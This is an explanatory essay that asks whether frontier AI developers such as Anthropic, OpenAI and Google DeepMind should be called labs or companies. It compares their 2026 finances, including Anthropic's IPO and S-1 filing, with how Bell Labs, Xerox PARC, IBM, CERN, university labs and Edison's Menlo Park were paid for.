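# How Frontier AI Developers Differ Commercially from Research Laboratories

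## The claim and the terms it rests on

Frontier AI developers are organisations that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. Journalists, investors and researchers often call them "AI labs". A research laboratory usually means an organisation, or a unit of one, whose main work is producing knowledge or inventions rather than selling products. The developers do a great deal of research, but they also sell software, raise money from investors, sign very large contracts for computing capacity and lobby governments, so people disagree about whether "lab" is still the right word.

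News outlets do not use the terms "lab" and "developer" consistently. Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, in an initial public offering (IPO). ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), an Associated Press story, described the company as the "first major artificial intelligence lab" to do so. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) called it an "artificial intelligence developer".

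### The four tests

A short and much-discussed case against the word appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. There, on 24 February 2025, sawyer (2025), in *Stop calling them labs*, proposed dropping "labs" for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and saying "AI companies" instead. The argument rests on four things that, according to sawyer, laboratories do not do and these companies do:

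- sell software directly to hundreds of millions of users, for billions of dollars in revenue;
- hire "armies of lobbyists" to control how governments regulate their work;
- compete for tens of billions of dollars from outside investors;
- announce capital spending of many billions, in partnership with governments at home and abroad.

A comparison with older technology firms supports the list. Nobody, to sawyer's knowledge, ever called Facebook, Amazon, Apple or Netflix a lab, though each employs many researchers. The claim is about each company as a whole, and sawyer grants that these companies contain real labs. The post accepts the word for the AI safety research groups FAR.AI, Redwood Research and METR, and for every academic group. A for-profit entity might qualify too, though sawyer is "skeptical by default". Calling profit-seeking corporations "labs" worries sawyer because it makes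 them sound harmless.

The post's author calls it a rant, written in one sitting and without sources, and readers replied with both agreement and objections. The evidence therefore has to come from elsewhere. Half of the argument is a generalisation about laboratories, which can be tested against the history of places such as Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T. The other half describes present-day companies and can be checked against their accounts, user counts and lobbying reports.

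Some of the tests can also be applied more exactly than others. A company either has "hundreds of millions" of users or does not, but "armies" does not specify a number. The fourth test, read strictly, requires government involvement, so a company building data centres with only private partners would not meet it.

The dispute over the name is older than the post. On LessWrong, a neighbouring forum with much discussion of AI risk, Arnold and Greenblatt's *Frontier AI Companies* defines the category as companies or organisations that push the limits of what AI can do, and lists "frontier lab" and "AI lab" as alternative terms. An earlier version of the page used the heading "AI Frontier Labs", which one of the page's editors had objected to as "a bad name" by October 2024.

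### Who the developers are in December 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic are standalone companies. Anthropic was founded in 2021 (Michigan Public, *AI giant Anthropic prepares to sell stock to the public*, 2026), and its shares now trade on the Nasdaq. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. OpenAI was still privately held when Anthropic listed. In June 2026, it confirmed that it had filed preliminary papers for its own share sale, but it had made no final decision on timing (Wehner, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, 2026).

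The other leading American developers are part of larger firms. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Meta's AI group belongs to the company that owns Facebook and Instagram.

xAI, which Elon Musk started and which makes the chatbot Grok, has changed hands. It merged in February 2026 with SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, and took the name SpaceXAI in July, according to Moon (2026), in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*. SpaceX itself went public in June. Anthropic's "first" therefore holds only for developers that stand alone, because SpaceX shareholders already owned a piece of one, and Alphabet's and Meta's had for years.

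Ownership affects what outsiders can measure. Anthropic's accounts cover only Anthropic. Alphabet sells Gemini through Google's existing products, alongside advertising and cloud services, so any separate sales figure for Google DeepMind depends on how someone divides the total. SpaceX reports its AI business as a separate segment, newly named "Super Intelligence" (EconoTimes, *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex*, 2026), but that segment is broader than the old xAI. According to Gerut's *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (2026), its growth came partly from leasing out computing capacity and buying Cursor, a maker of programming tools, as well as from Grok. Gerut also lists reported deals with Anthropic and Google, which compete with Grok.

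The test about outside investors also fits these units awkwardly. A division funded by its parent doesn't need to compete for investors' money, although it does compete for a share of the parent's budget.

### Training a model and running it

The models these companies sell are very large mathematical functions containing billions of adjustable numbers. In training, the developer feeds a model enormous quantities of text, computer code and images. The model predicts a missing piece, usually the next fragment of text. Software measures how far off the prediction was and adjusts the numbers to make the next prediction slightly better. The developer repeats this over trillions of fragments, on many thousands of specialised chips. The developer then trains the model further on scored tasks, such as writing code that passes a test or giving answers that human raters prefer. The result is a file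 of numbers that is very expensive to produce, and the cost of producing it is the same whether or not anyone pays to use it.

Running the model, which engineers call inference, begins when a customer sends a request. The model's numbers no longer change, and chips use them to compute an answer one token at a time. A token is typically a short word or part of a longer one. Developers charge many of their customers by the token. Token use brought in most of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and subscriptions brought in a smaller part, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). The cost of running a model rises with sales, but developers pay for training first and have to earn that money back.

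Both activities use compute, the processing capacity of those chips. The same chips can train an experimental model one week and serve customers the next, so a large contract for compute does not by itself show how much of the capacity is for research.

A developer can buy or rent its compute, and the two appear very differently in its accounts. Capital expenditure is money spent in a given period on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips. A compute commitment is a signed contract to buy or lease capacity in future years, and the developer has usually not yet paid most of the money. Anthropic had committed $895.4 billion by early November 2026, of which $70 billion was due within twelve months, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026).

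### Revenue, profit and loss

Recognised revenue is the sales a company has booked in a past period under accounting rules, while run-rate revenue is recent sales scaled up to a year. Anthropic recognised $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about $17 billion of it in the third quarter. Multiplying that quarter's revenue by four gives a run-rate of $68 billion. Using the run-rate isn't dishonest, but it is a projection, and for a company growing this fast it will always be far higher than recognised revenue.

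Profit is harder to measure. Anthropic's result for the first half of 2026 ranged from a loss of $80.7 billion to a gain of a few billion, depending on the measure. *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the first three figures below from The Register, a technology news site. The cash figure is from *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

| Measure | Anthropic, January to June 2026 | What it counts |
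| --- | --- | --- |
| Operating result | Loss of $693 million | Revenue minus the costs of running the business, such as staff, compute and marketing |
| Adjusted operating result | Profit of $1.6 billion | The same, after leaving out items the company chooses to exclude, usually staff pay in shares |
| Net result | Loss of $80.7 billion | Everything, including interest, tax and changes in the value of financial contracts |
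| Cash flow | Inflow of $3.9 billion | Money coming in minus money going out, apart from sums raised from investors |

Most of the distance between the operating loss and the net loss is one accounting adjustment of $72.4 billion. Anthropic had raised part of its money through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. When the company's value goes up, the shares behind each note are worth more, so the company owes its noteholders something more valuable than before. It has to book that increase as a loss, although no money leaves the building. As Mowshowitz points out, the enormous "loss" was a result of the stock going up. (Take away the adjustment and the operating loss, and about $7.6 billion of other items remains, so the notes are most of the story but not quite all of it.)

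*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports a third-quarter operating loss of $567 million, again far smaller than the net loss, which was $23.3 billion. The operating result better shows whether a developer's sales cover its costs. The adjusted result deserves more suspicion because the company decides what to leave out, and paying staff in shares does cost the existing owners something.

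### Which figures deserve trust

The best public source on a developer's finances is usually its S-1, the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before selling shares to the public. It contains the company's accounts, a description of who controls it and a long list of risks. A company may first submit a confidential draft for the SEC to review. Anthropic announced on 1 June 2026 that it had done so. It filed the public version on 26 October and an amended version with third-quarter results a week later.

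Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) leaves the price and number of shares blank on its cover and lists the company under industry code 7372, which covers prepackaged software. The cover also states that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the contents and that claiming otherwise is a crime, so the SEC's review does not certify that the filing is true. Readers still have reason to believe an S-1, because an independent accounting firm must audit its full-year accounts and investors can sue over serious misstatements. US rules let a company include quarterly and half-year figures without an audit, so some numbers in a filing are more reliable than others.

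Announcements are weaker evidence, mainly because the company chooses the subject, the timing and the measure. They can still establish simple facts. SpaceX confirmed the purchase of xAI in a statement on its website, signed by Musk, so the deal certainly took place. The price is less certain. Bloomberg's *Musk's SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) put xAI's share of the combined value at $250 billion, citing unnamed people familiar with the deal.

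That figure is a leak, and leaks are the hardest to assess. Some prove accurate. Before Anthropic's accounts were public, *Anthropic's S-1*, from the investor site Augment, compiled press reports that included a projected first operating profit in the second quarter. The amended filing later showed an operating profit of $974 million for that quarter. But a reader at the time could not have known whether the projection was sound, who had supplied it, or what costs it left out. Sometimes another company's filing resolves the question. Augment notes that a reported contract under which Anthropic pays xAI $1.25 billion a month for compute came to light in SpaceX's filings, not Anthropic's.

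OpenAI is an example of why the distinction matters in practice. While a company's S-1 is confidential, the public cannot see the accounts in it and has to rely on announcements and leaks.

### Comparing like with like

Any comparison with an older company or laboratory has to use the same measure on both sides, but published figures for even one company can differ. Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading. ABC News valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion at that price, while Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, gave a figure $450 billion lower. At the closing price, these valuations imply about 18.0 billion and 13.4 billion shares. The higher figure most likely includes shares that staff and other holders have a right to receive but do not own yet. Either count is defensible, but a comparison that used one for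 Anthropic and the other for Facebook would be worthless. A valuation is also different from the amount of money raised. The share sale brought in $81.3 billion, according to CBS News.

Age also affects the comparison. Anthropic is about five years old, so its natural counterparts are Amazon in 1999 and Facebook in 2009, rather than those companies today. OpenAI, founded in December 2015, is nearly eleven, which corresponds to Amazon in about 2005 and Facebook in about 2015. Age can also be counted from a company's first big product. OpenAI spent its early years without a mass-market product, so this method makes it look much younger and its growth much faster. For an industrial laboratory that ran for half a century under one owner, a peak year is probably a fairer match than its fifth year.

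Past sums also need converting into 2026 dollars, which means multiplying an amount from year *t* by *P*₂₀₂₆ / *P*ₜ, where *P* is a price index such as the US consumer price index. If prices have risen fivefold since then, $2 billion becomes $10 billion. This corrects only for inflation. The American economy has also grown, so the same converted sum was a bigger share of it fifty years ago than it is now. Ratios avoid most of these problems. Research intensity, which is spending on research and development divided by revenue, needs no conversion because both amounts are in the dollars of the same year.

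## How research laboratories were paid for

The argument against the word "lab" assumes that laboratories don't fund themselves by selling to the public and courting investors, and most of the famous ones didn't. AT&T's telephone subscribers paid for Bell Labs through their bills, and Xerox and IBM paid for research out of company revenue. Governments pay for Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, and for CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Universities and nonprofit institutes rely largely on grants. The table gives one year's budget for each of the larger laboratories, along with rounded inflation adjustments based on the US consumer price index.

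| Laboratory | Year | Budget at the time | In 2026 dollars | Staff | Who paid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bell Labs | 1975 | $656.5 million | $4 billion | Almost 16,000 | Mostly AT&T and its manufacturing arm |
| Xerox PARC | 1970–1983, yearly average | $11–12 million | $50–60 million | A few hundred | Xerox |
| IBM, all research and development | 2024 | $7.5 billion | $8 billion | About 3,000 in the research division | IBM |
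| Los Alamos | 2024 | About $5 billion | $5–5.5 billion | More than 15,000 | US government |
| CERN | 2022 | 1.4 billion Swiss francs | $1.7 billion | About 2,700 | Member states |

### Bell Labs and the telephone bill

Bell Telephone Laboratories began work as a separate company on 1 January 1925. AT&T and its equipment manufacturer, Western Electric, each owned half of it, so no outsider could buy shares. Jon Gertner's history *The Idea Factory* (2012) puts the laboratories' first budget at about $12 million, roughly $230 million in 2026 dollars.

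Fifty years later the budget was nearly twenty times larger in real terms. Physics Today's *Bell Labs executives express concern over antitrust suit*, from February 1976, lists where the 1975 money came from:

| Source | Millions of dollars | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Western Electric | 320.2 | 48.8% |
| AT&T | 223.5 | 34.1% |
| Local telephone companies, directly | 62.5 | 9.5% |
| Government | 49.5 | 7.5% |
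| Other | 0.8 | 0.1% |

Of the two big funders, Western Electric paid for the design of specific products it would later manufacture, while AT&T paid for research and "fundamental development", meaning early engineering not yet tied to any one product. For scale, the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American university science, had a budget of $710 million in fiscal 1976.

AT&T got its share from the local telephone companies it controlled, under agreements called licence contracts. Until October 1974, each company paid AT&T 1% of its adjusted revenue. After that, AT&T worked out the cost of its central services every year and divided it among the companies. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision No. 90362* (1979) gives the figures for one of them, Pacific Telephone. Pacific's fee rose from $12.2 million in 1965 to $46.7 million in 1975, and the part that went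 to Bell Labs rose from $6.5 million to $19.2 million. Bell Labs' share of the fee fell from 53% to 41% because the cost of AT&T's other central services grew faster.

Regulation made this a very comfortable way to pay for science. In simplified form, a regulated telephone company could collect revenue of

*R* = *E* + *rB*

where *E* is its approved expenses, *B* is the value of its plant and *r* is the rate of return that the regulator permits. The licence fee counted as an expense. If AT&T spent another dollar on research and the regulator approved it, *R* went up by a dollar, so subscribers paid and shareholders lost nothing. The Wall Street Journal's *What Legendary R&D Organization Bell Labs Can Teach Us About Innovation* (2026) likewise credits "accounting conventions", along with AT&T's sheer size, for the Labs' enormous budget.

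The arrangement's weak point was that it needed the regulator's approval. Two accountants on the California commission's staff spent about two years examining the fee. Bell Labs had charged $218 million to research and fundamental development in the year to April 1976, and the accountants concluded that $153.9 million of it was really product development, which Western Electric should have paid for. Western Electric's competitors cited a project classed as "systems engineering", on which Bell Labs had authority to spend nearly $7 million over two years. They argued that the work was entirely about business telephone equipment, including an office switchboard called Dimension. The project covered market studies and pricing models as well as engineering.

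The commission agreed that telephone subscribers should not pay to develop products that Western Electric sold against rivals. It could not stop the payments and could only decide how much of them counted in *E*. But the staff's method was rather sweeping. They classed nearly all basic research as product-related, partly because it had led to the transistor and the laser. By that standard, research could count as "pure" only if it did not lead to useful products.

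At the same hearings, Dr. McKay of Bell Labs estimated that about a quarter of the licence money went on basic research and about 40% on applied research. Basic research therefore received about $55 million of the $218 million in licence money, or some 8% of the whole budget. Adding applied research brings the share to a little over a fifth, so most of Bell Labs' work was engineering for its owner.

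The remaining research ranged widely. Bruce Hannay, the vice-president in charge of it, told Physics Today that the Labs were "generous in our interpretation about what might be relevant". They employed people in psychology, economics and astrophysics, but not in experimental high-energy physics. Hannay's practical reason for charging research to the telephone companies was that nobody could say how much of a given physics programme belonged in the price of a given switch.

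### What share of AT&T's revenue it took

The FCC, the federal telephone regulator, recorded revenue of $28.3 billion for all reporting telephone carriers in 1974 and $35.6 billion in 1976. The midpoint, about $32 billion, is an estimate for 1975. That total includes companies AT&T did not own. The Bell companies took in about nine-tenths of it, or $29 billion, judging by 1973 revenue in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* against AT&T. Bell Labs' $656.5 million was therefore a little over 2% of its parent's telephone revenue.

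Bell Labs kept growing until AT&T's monopoly ended. Time reported that in the early 1980s the Labs had an annual budget of $1.6 billion and a staff of 22,500, including 3,000 with doctorates.

Bell Labs did not have to sell its inventions to customers. The Labs designed equipment, Western Electric built it, the local companies bought it, and subscribers paid a monthly charge for service that used it. The No. 4 ESS, a long-distance switching machine that went into operation in 1976, cost Western Electric more than $400 million, including $150 million for development. Hannay argued that a company with a smaller commitment to research could not have taken on such a project, though a guaranteed buyer must also have helped.

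### The patents Bell had to give away

In 1949 the US government sued AT&T, accusing it of monopolising telephone equipment, and asked a court to separate it from Western Electric. The Defense Department, which relied on Bell Labs for military research, pressed to keep the company whole. The case ended in January 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court enforces. AT&T kept Western Electric but had to stay out of every business other than telecommunications. It also had to license its existing patents to almost anyone without royalties, and could charge only "reasonable" royalties on later patents.

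The decree covered 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of all unexpired patents in the United States. Before it, Bell had usually charged royalties of 1% to 6% of a product's net sales price.

Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, measured what other inventors did with this windfall. A new patent must cite the older patents it builds on, so they counted citations to Bell's patents by other companies. The difficulty is knowing how many citations there would have been anyway. They took Bell patents published before the lawsuit and matched each one to patents from other owners with the same publication year, the same technology class and the same number of earlier citations. That gave 4,533 Bell patents and 70,180 matched ones. For each year *t*, the estimated effect is

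*β*ₜ = (average citations per Bell patent) − (weighted average citations per matched patent).

Citations to the two groups of patents moved together up to 1954, which is the main reason to trust the comparison. Citations to Bell's patents pulled ahead in 1955, when people in the industry could already have known that free licensing was coming. The gap closed around 1960, the average expiry date of the patents in the sample. Follow-on patenting rose by 17%, or about 1,000 citations, over the first five years. It rose by 32% among start-ups and individual inventors, but by only about 6% among large, old companies.

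None of the gain appeared in telecommunications equipment. About 42% of Bell's patents were in that industry, but AT&T's local companies still bought from Western Electric, so a rival with free access to the technology had almost nobody to sell to. The journal version of the study (Watzinger and colleagues, 2020) also describes a lasting increase in innovation confined to other markets. Citations are an imperfect measure because patent examiners add some of them, but an examiner would have had no obvious reason to favour Bell's patents from 1955 onwards.

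A good deal of Bell Labs' openness was a condition of keeping the telephone monopoly, which complicates the common picture of the lab as a kind of public university owned by a telephone company. Its inventions spread widely, and Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, credited the antitrust suit with getting the independent semiconductor industry started. Most of the duty to share ended with the monopoly, as the title of a 1983 article, *Bell Labs Won't Have to Share Ideas as Much*, suggests.

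### Xerox and IBM

Xerox opened its Palo Alto Research Center, PARC, in 1970, when patents still protected its hold on the plain-paper copier market. PARC's funding was simpler than that of Bell Labs. Head office gave it a budget out of company profits, and no product division had to approve its projects. Fortune magazine reported in 1983 that Xerox had spent $150 million on PARC since 1970, the figure used to calculate the yearly average in the table. At that average, PARC cost perhaps a quarter of one per cent of Xerox's 1977 revenue of about $5 billion.

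PARC's researchers built the Alto, a personal computer with windows and a mouse, in 1973. They also invented Ethernet, the standard way of connecting computers in a building, and developed the laser printer. None of these had a customer waiting, as a Bell switch did. PARC had to persuade a division in another city, with its own profit targets, to turn a prototype into a product. Xerox did not sell an office computer based on the Alto's ideas until 1981, at more than $16,000 a machine. By then Apple's engineers had visited PARC and started on their own version.

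Laser printing alone earned Xerox many times what its PARC laboratory had cost, according to Michael Hiltzik's *Dealers of Lightning* (1999). The book disputes the common account that Xerox paid for PARC's inventions and got nothing from them. The laser printer was also the PARC invention closest to Xerox's copier business.

IBM was also slow to turn research into products, and it tried to fix this by changing how it paid for research. For decades its research division, founded in 1945, drew on a central fund from the whole company. In 1970 one of its researchers, Edgar Codd, described the relational database, which stores information in linked tables and now underlies most business software. IBM was earning good money from an older kind of database and did not sell a relational one until 1981, two years after the small company that became Oracle. During the 1980s IBM expanded "joint programmes",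 in which the research division and a product division planned and paid for work together. Research reached customers sooner, but researchers had somewhat less freedom to choose their own problems.

IBM doesn't publish a separate budget for its research division. The $7.5 billion in the table is the company's total spending on research and development, about 12% of its revenue, and most of it goes to product development. The figure is therefore an upper limit on what IBM spends on research and isn't directly comparable to PARC's budget.

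AT&T, IBM and Xerox all had unusual market power. High profits from their protected markets paid for their laboratories, but their market position also led to antitrust action, and American authorities made all three share patents. IBM signed a consent decree in 1956, one day after AT&T, and Xerox agreed to license its copier patents in 1975.

### Why companies retreated from research

Corporate laboratories of this kind became rarer after about 1980. *The Changing Structure of American Innovation*, published by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, documents the change. Its evidence, compiled by the economists Ashish Arora, Sharon Belenzon, Andrea Patacconi and Jungkyu Suh, includes a century of business history, spending surveys, counts of scientific articles by company employees, and patent records. Basic and applied research fell from about 30% of American companies' research and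 development spending in 1985 to less than 20% in 2015. Universities took over more of the science, and large companies concentrated on development.

This was a change in what companies bought rather than a collapse in overall spending. AT&T's 1995 annual report (*Exhibit 13*) shows research and development rising from $2.5 billion in 1985, the year after the break-up, to $3.7 billion in 1995, or from 4.0% of revenue to 4.7%, so research intensity alone would not have revealed the decline. In 1996 AT&T spun off its equipment business as Lucent, and most of Bell Labs went with it.

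One explanation is that competitors can use the findings a company's researchers publish. The company gains when its own inventors use them and loses when competitors do. Arora, Belenzon and Lia Sheer tested this by tracking which patents cited companies' scientific articles. In the chart that NBER reproduces from their 2021 study, the measure of citations by rivals rises about tenfold, from 0.0005 to 0.005 by 2015, while the measure of citations by the company itself rises about fivefold. AT&T had much less to fear from competitors before 1984, since hardly anyone else could sell telephone equipment to its local companies.

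Government purchasing may also be part of the explanation. Belenzon and Larisa Cioaca have documented changes in how federal agencies award contracts. The prospect of a large government order gives a company a reason to do research beforehand, and that incentive weakens when contracts no longer offer such a prospect.

Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2025), in *The reorganization of the American innovation ecosystem*, found that patents now draw less on novel science, and that the drop is correlated with large firms' withdrawal from research, especially in the physical sciences. The correlation doesn't establish the cause. Companies may have stopped turning new science into products because they closed their laboratories, or they may have closed them because new physics and chemistry had become harder to use. The first explanation is plausible because physicists and switching engineers at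 Bell Labs worked in the same buildings.

### State money

The federal government has been Los Alamos's main customer since 1943. Congress funds the Department of Energy, whose nuclear security agency pays a contractor to run the laboratory. The University of California was the sole contractor until 2006 and is now part of the partnership that holds the contract. Most of what the laboratory produces goes to the government, as weapons designs and assurance that old warheads still work. Part of its budget also pays for small-scale manufacturing of plutonium cores for new warheads.

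Government funding can overlap with corporate research. AT&T ran Sandia National Laboratories, which engineered nuclear weapons, for more than four decades. Bell Labs' own 1975 budget included $49.5 million in government money, separate from Sandia's funding.

CERN belongs to its member states, which number more than twenty. Each pays a share of the annual budget in proportion to its national income, so Germany pays about a fifth. The founding convention of 1953 rules out military work and requires CERN to publish its results or make them generally available. Most of the physicists who use its machines, more than 10,000 of them, are paid by their home universities and don't appear in CERN's staff or its budget. The budget therefore understates what the research costs. (The construction of CERN's largest accelerator is a matter of capital spending, and much bigger than any one year's operations.)

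CERN has no product and no sales department. Tim Berners-Lee invented the World Wide Web there in 1989, but CERN had no business that could use it. It put the software in the public domain in 1993, and other people made fortunes from the web. Few laboratories differ more from frontier AI developers in how they reach customers.

### Grants

A university laboratory is usually a professor with a group of students and junior researchers, and its budget is whatever grants the professor can win. The professor writes a proposal, other scientists in the field score it, and a funding agency pays the university for a few years, with an extra percentage for buildings and administration. American universities spent about $109 billion on research and development in fiscal 2023, and the federal government provided 55% of it. Johns Hopkins University spent the most, about $3.8 billion, although a large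 part of that went through a laboratory that works mainly for the military. Universities compete and lobby for this money, but their funders don't receive shares in return.

The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets universities own patents on inventions that federal grants paid for. Universities usually license these patents to a company, often one the inventors started. The company sells the products, so the university does not become a business itself. Stanford, for example, owned the patent on Google's original method of ranking web pages. It took Google shares as payment for the license and later sold them for $336 million.

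Nonprofit institutes are funded in much the same way, with more money from wealthy donors. The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, which Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen set up in 2014, is the closest of them to a frontier developer because it trains language models, which it gives away with their training data. In 2025 the National Science Foundation and the chipmaker Nvidia announced $152 million of support for that work over five years. That is roughly $30 million a year, about half of what PARC cost in today's money and far less than training a frontier model requires.

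### Edison had investors

Thomas Edison's laboratory at Menlo Park, New Jersey, opened in 1876, and many historians regard it as the first industrial research laboratory. It was a business from the start, and Edison paid for it by selling inventions, mostly to telegraph companies. Western Union, the largest of them, bought the rights to an improved telephone transmitter for $100,000, payable over seventeen years.

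In October 1878, before Edison had a bulb that worked for long, a group of financiers that included partners of J. P. Morgan formed the Edison Electric Light Company to fund his work on electric light. They put in $50,000 at first, less than $2 million in 2026 dollars, and in return the company received the rights to Edison's lighting patents. Edison kept most of the shares. The money paid for several dozen workers, a machine shop and many failed filaments.

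As Menlo Park shows, a laboratory can raise money from investors on the promise of a product that doesn't exist yet. This counts against the idea that any outside investment stops a place from being a laboratory, though not against Sawyer's test, which concerns tens of billions of dollars. What Edison did after the bulb worked is perhaps more telling. He set up separate companies to make lamps, generators and cables, and in 1881 moved to New York to build a power station. Menlo Park faded as the business grew. Several of the Edison companies ended up in General Electric, and people came to speak of them as manufacturers.

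### Counting the laboratory or its owner

Whether Bell Labs passes sawyer's commercial tests depends on whether AT&T is counted with it. On its own, Bell Labs fails all of them, because it had no subscribers, sold no shares to the public, and took its money from affiliated companies and the government. AT&T was a large telephone business that nobody called a lab. At the end of 1973 its companies served 113.2 million telephones, 82% of those in the country, and the U.S. Department of Justice put its revenue from telephone service at about $22 billion, or roughly $165 billion in 2026 dollars. In the 1950s it employed close to 600,000 people, about a hundred times as many as Bell Labs.

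Bell Labs was a separate corporation with its own president and budget, but its freedom came from its owner's business. In Physics Today's *Resuscitating industrial research without monopoly money*, Michael Riordan argues that Bell Labs could give its best scientists such latitude because AT&T had a regulated monopoly, and that a few pennies of every dollar people paid for long-distance calls supported research and development. In the summer of 1974, a few months before the Justice Department sued to break up AT&T, the Labs' president, William Baker, told a Senate subcommittee that the idea of Bell Labs surviving outside the Bell System "would be laughable were it not so sinister and so ominous". Baker had an obvious interest in saying so, but the Labs' later history gives his warning some support.

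The owner also decided what to do with the inventions. Butler (2010), a historian of Western Electric who replied to Riordan, accepts that monopoly paid for the science but adds that AT&T often delayed introducing the results. A monopoly could space out the release of disruptive products so that each earned an adequate return, which a company with competitors can't safely do.

The distinction separates Google DeepMind from OpenAI and Anthropic. Alphabet can be compared to AT&T and Google DeepMind to Bell Labs, with advertising revenue in place of telephone bills, so a person could consistently call the unit a lab and its parent a company. OpenAI and Anthropic have no parent to sell products for them. Each combines the roles of Bell Labs, Western Electric and the telephone company, but without a monopoly. Its researchers, sales staff and the people who negotiate with investors all work for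 the same organisation, so the name for that organisation has to cover all of them.

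## How DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic became businesses

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each did research for at least two years before outsiders could buy anything they made. During that time, investors and then Google funded DeepMind, donors funded OpenAI, and Anthropic had shareholders from the start.

### DeepMind's loans and internal sales

Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Huxiu's *DeepMind往事* (2026), a Chinese essay based on a biography and a documentary about Hassabis, describes the early funding. The venture capitalist Peter Thiel paid $2.3 million for almost half the company, and Elon Musk invested $5 million. A 2013 round raised $25 million, more than half of it from a representative of the Hong Kong billionaire Li Ka-shing. According to the essay,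 Hassabis grew tired of proving DeepMind's worth to investors and wanted Google's computing power. Google bought the company in 2014 for £400 million, about $650 million at the time, and agreed to let it run independently.

DeepMind remained a separate British company, so it still had to publish accounts. The table gives three years on either side of a change in how Google paid for it.

| Year | Revenue | Profit or loss |
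| --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 | £54.4 million | Loss of £302.2 million |
| 2018 | £102.8 million | Loss of £470.2 million |
| 2019 | £265.5 million | Loss of £476.6 million |
| 2022 | £1,081 million | Profit of £61 million |
| 2023 | £1,527 million | Profit of £113 million |
| 2024 | £1,325 million | Profit of £174 million |

In the first period, DeepMind spent far more than it took in and borrowed to cover the gap. Staff cost £398 million in 2018, nearly four times that year's revenue, according to Bloomberg's *Alphabet's DeepMind Takes on Billion-Dollar Debt and Loses $572 Million*. By then DeepMind owed £1.04 billion, including £883 million to Alphabet, according to City AM's *Google-owned AI firm Deepmind suffers ballooning losses as debt mounts*. Bloomberg's *Google Waives $1.5 Billion DeepMind Loan as AI Costs Mount* reported that one of Google's Irish companies waived a £1.1 billion loan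 in 2019.

When a parent company forgives a loan to its subsidiary, it has in effect given the subsidiary a budget. Xerox funded PARC in much the same way, although DeepMind's loss in 2018 was more than ten times PARC's average annual cost, adjusted for inflation.

DeepMind reported its first profit, £43.8 million, for 2020, when its revenue more than tripled. It gave no specific reason for the increase, but ITPro's *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit* pointed out that it sold only to Google companies. The extra revenue must therefore have come from inside the group. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2024) explicitly defines all of the company's 2023 turnover as payment for research and development from other Alphabet companies. This is close to how AT&T's companies paid for Bell Labs.

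DeepMind's profits are therefore a poor measure of demand for its work. In 2024 its revenue fell by £202 million but its profit rose by £61 million, because other Alphabet companies charged it less for what they supplied, according to its *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for that year. DeepMind paid a £175 million dividend in 2023, more than it earned that year, and it relies on a written promise of financial support from Google.

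DeepMind's own accounts show no substantial outside sales in any year up to 2024. Outside customers do pay for DeepMind's models, but through Google, which began charging for a version of its Gemini chatbot in February 2024.

DeepMind's accounts also cover less of the organisation than they used to. In 2023, after ChatGPT had caught Google unprepared, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, to form Google DeepMind. The British company's directors wrote that the merger had "no impact" on its operations, but their description of the business changed. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2022 gives its speciality as "the research and application of cutting edge machine learning" and its mission as solving intelligence. A year later the speciality was "AI systems development". Boilerplate in company accounts is weak evidence of a change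 in the work, but Google DeepMind was by then building Google's main AI product.

Google increased its control over DeepMind again in August 2026. Hassabis moved from chief executive to chairman, and nobody replaced him as chief executive. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and reports directly to Google's chief executive. *Behind the exit of DeepMind's CEO* (Nolan, 2026) reports that three DeepMind engineers said Google was absorbing the lab. A Google spokesperson replied that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy.

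### OpenAI on donations

OpenAI began partly as a response to Google's lead. In May 2015 Sam Altman emailed Musk that humanity almost certainly could not stop AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, which collects documents from Musk's later lawsuit.

The founders set up OpenAI as a nonprofit that December. In its 2016 application for tax exemption, OpenAI told the US tax authority that it did "not plan to play any role in developing commercial products or equipment", according to the Associated Press article *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. It also promised to make its research freely available. Its assets at the time included a $10 million loan from Altman.

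The public heard that donors had committed $1 billion. Altman and Greg Brockman, another founder, had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk thought such a small number would sound "hopeless" and offered to cover whatever others did not give. According to OpenAI (2024), Musk actually gave less than $45 million and other donors gave more than $90 million.

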